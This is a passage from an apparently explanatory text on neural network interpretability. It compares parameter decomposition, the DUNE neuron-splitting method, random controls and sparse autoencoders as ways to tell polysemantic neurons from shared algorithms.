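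They attribute this partly to the geometry of the model's representations. The collections occupy different regions, and neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. If we go as far as possible in any direction within one region, we are likely to find a group of similar sentences. The same direction leads to a different group in another region, so the unit need not represent any of the patterns.

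The researchers also checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activity rose. In the novels, 27 percent of the combinations of units and words showed such a trend. Only about 6 percent of all combinations showed a trend in the same direction in both the novels and the first set of Wikipedia passages, roughly twice what chance would give, so only a minority of the patterns carry over between collections. Testing a description on the unit's whole range of activity, in several kinds of text, is much safer than relying on its top examples.

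### Splitting the weights

Test 6 divides a neuron or its weights into parts and checks whether each part works without the others. Parameter decomposition does this for a whole network. Braun and colleagues introduced one version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It treats all the network's weights as one long vector and trains a set of components that must add up to it. Each input should need only a few components, and each component should be simple. To choose the components for an input, the method uses gradients to estimate each component's effect and keeps a fixed number with the largest estimated effects.

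This took a lot of computation, because every component was as large as the network itself. Researchers also had to guess how many components would be needed at the same time. Gradient estimates of a component's effect are also often inaccurate.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one parts of individual weight matrices:

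$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each part reads one pattern, $v_c$, from the layer's input and writes one pattern, $u_c$, to its output. For every input to the network, a small learned function predicts each part's importance, $g_c$, as a number from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A part with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. A separate penalty keeps the importances low, so a part should get a high importance only if the network needs it.

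The researchers first tried this on the autoencoder from Case 1 with five features in two dimensions. They allowed 20 parts, and the method used five, each matching one feature's direction almost exactly. They then inserted a layer that passes both dimensions on unchanged, a very simple step that all five features share. The method found the same five feature parts, plus two parts for the new layer. Splitting that layer by feature would have given five parts. The attribution-based method had failed on this network.

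*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used both random strengths and strengths that an optimiser chose to damage the output as much as possible. The decomposition had 9,972 active parts, of which the model needed about 205 at each position in a text. Using only those parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training.

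One of these parts matters at 97 percent of positions. Removing it greatly reduced the model's attention to recent tokens, and the researchers traced this effect across several attention heads. The part seems to be a single step that the model uses in texts on almost any subject.

The method also has some protection against splitting a shared step by topic. Suppose it replaced one step with ten full-strength copies, each for a different topic. On any input, nine copies would count as unnecessary. The method gives unnecessary parts random strengths, so those nine would average half strength, and the total would be 5.5 times the correct size. When the researchers varied the available parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count of active parts. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used correspondingly more units.

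However, the parts are not as independent as the method intends, and some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts change the output drastically. In a search for harmful strengths of these parts, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, but they don't know how much is enough.

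A single part can also do two jobs. If A and B both feed neuron N, their weights have the form

$$u v_A^\top + u v_B^\top = u(v_A+v_B)^\top,$$

which is still one rank-one part. The importance penalty is the same whether A and B have separate parts or share one, as long as they never occur together. The researchers therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a part is needed. If A and B each occur ten times in a batch, separate parts cost $2 \times 10\log_2 11$, or 69, while a joint part costs $20\log_2 21$, or 88. Even so, they saw signs in some decompositions of parts with two unrelated jobs, one for positive activity and one for negative.

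This penalty would also split the input weights of a neuron that computes "A or B", because the algebra is the same. To tell the two networks in the worked example apart, we have to look at the output weights. With unrelated features, the weight from N to the neuron that reads A matters when A is present, and the weight to the neuron that reads B matters when B is present. With a single variable, the same output weight matters whether A or B is present.

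### DUNE: one unit for each concept

DUNE splits individual neurons instead of decomposing the whole network. Bağcı and colleagues collect the parts of images that activate a neuron most, then multiply each incoming weight by the activity it receives to get the exact contribution of every unit in the previous layer. A clustering method groups image parts with similar contributions and determines the number of groups automatically.

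One new unit per group then replaces the neuron. Each weight goes to the group or groups where its contribution is clearly largest. If no group stands out, all the new units share the weight equally. In an invented example, a neuron has weights of 2 from fur, 1.5 from wheels and 0.4 from outdoor scenes. A cat unit might get weights of 2, 0 and 0.2, and a car unit 0, 1.5 and 0.2. The new units' values before the activation function always add up to the old neuron's.

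The table compares DUNE with the original units of DINOv2's last layer and two of the strongest sparse autoencoders. The third column shows how well a one-concept description predicts a unit's activity, both strong and weak, across all the images.

| Method | Coherence of top images | Match to one concept | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
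| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

The unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that the split is right. Even a random division of the weights would leave the accuracy at 84.3 percent, because the units would still add up to the same value. The other two columns are better evidence that the new units are more specific.

The researchers also tested the new units in a model that writes captions for images, by suppressing the units most responsible for a concept such as "cake". At several levels of removal, this preserved more of the rest of the caption than suppressing the original neurons or the units of four sparse autoencoders. So the new units do work separately to some extent.

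But DUNE does not distinguish unrelated features from a shared algorithm, because it assumes that different inputs from the previous layer mean different concepts. It would probably split the quote detector of Case 6 into a unit for single quotes and a unit for double quotes, although the attention head needs only a signal that a string opens there.

We could learn more from the split by combining it with test 2. If both features are present in the worked example and we remove B's contribution to N, N falls from 3 to 2. This corrects the reading of A from 2 to 1 in the network with unrelated features, while the result stays at 1 in the network with the single variable.

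### Controls with random directions and random layers

People find patterns easily, so these tests need controls that should contain no pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether the sentences had been chosen for activating a direction or picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most activated a unit, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but annotators clearly found patterns about as often for random directions as for units.

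A coherent set of top examples is therefore little evidence that a unit is special. The units here were the 768 numbers in the model's final representation of a sentence. They have no activation functions of their own, so this may apply less to MLP neurons, which do.

Random layers are a useful control for claims about computation, because Hänni and colleagues proved that when few inputs are present, the AND of any two inputs can be read from a wide enough random layer (Case 3). We can see why with four ReLU neurons that have no biases and whose weights from the two inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

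| Inputs present | Activations of the four neurons |
|---|---|
| First only | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Second only | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Both | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding the outer two activations, subtracting the middle two and halving the result gives 0, 0 and 1. A random layer has many neurons of each kind, so a similar readout works for every pair. If a simple classifier can read "A and B" from a trained layer, we should attribute that to training only if the same classifier does worse on a random layer.

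Sparse autoencoders also need controls, because they can reproduce a layer's activity well without finding the parts that produced it. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The Sparse Transformer in Case 5 allows a stricter check, because its layer's output is by construction a sum of contributions from at most eight known neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on that output, with as many units as the layer had neurons and the same limit of eight active at a time. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest learned one was only 0.47, compared with 0.71 for a transcoder.

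### Shared algorithms on mixed neurons

A neuron can take part in a shared algorithm and also carry unrelated features. Suppose N in the single-variable network also has an activation of 1 for an unrelated feature C, and another neuron, R, has an activation of 1 when C is present. The later neurons now use N − R in place of N, so C alone correctly gives 0. Swapping N's activation between A and B inputs is still harmless. But if we put N's activation of 2 from an A input into a C input, N − R becomes 1, and the network wrongly detects "A or B".

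The tests therefore apply to pairs of responses, and one neuron can pass for A and B but fail for A and C. In a real network, it would be better to find the direction that represents the shared variable and swap only the activity along it, because this leaves the neurons' other features in place.

The stochastic decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to the network from Case 4 also gave a mixed result. The weights into its 50 neurons split into 100 parts, one for each input feature. The output weights split into 50 parts, but a single feature needed many of them at once, so the researchers regard them as one step that writes out the activity of the whole layer. Separate mechanisms therefore read the features into the neurons, and a common one writes the results. (The 100 parts need not be 100 separate computations, given the extra term that Bhagat and colleagues found in the targets.)

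In a version with the neurons spread over two layers, the shared step spanned both. Tests on one neuron, or even one layer, could easily miss such a step.

### Who decides what is unrelated

Features may seem unrelated only because the observer has missed a connection. A neuron that responded to leap days, the Summer Olympics and US presidential elections would look polysemantic until someone noticed that all three normally fall in years divisible by four. Some features may also be useful to a network without matching any concept that people already have.

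One way to tell a shared algorithm from unrelated features is to test predictions. If the neuron detects years divisible by four, it should respond to 1896 and not to 1898. We couldn't predict this from a list of three topics. If nobody can find such a rule, the neuron may be polysemantic, or the rule may be hard to find.

We can also define "related" by how the network uses the neuron. Every neuron sends the same signal in both contexts because its output weights are fixed, so a shared signal is not enough. The "John" neuron described near the beginning is plausibly a shared step because the same effect, a higher probability of "John", is useful in both passages. A neuron for cats and cars has two uses if one later neuron uses its signal to detect cats and another uses it to detect cars. We can distinguish these cases with Test 4, without judging whether cats resemble cars.

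This still depends partly on the observer, who has to choose which later result to check and how large an error to accept. Parameter decomposition depends less on human concepts, because it looks for a short description of the weights. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a part is, and the settings affect the result. In the network from Case 4, a weaker importance penalty gave a single common step for the output weights, while a stronger one split them into roughly one part per feature. The stronger penalty also made the reconstruction worse, which is a reason to prefer the common step. A split that appears at only one setting is probably a poor guide to how the network works.
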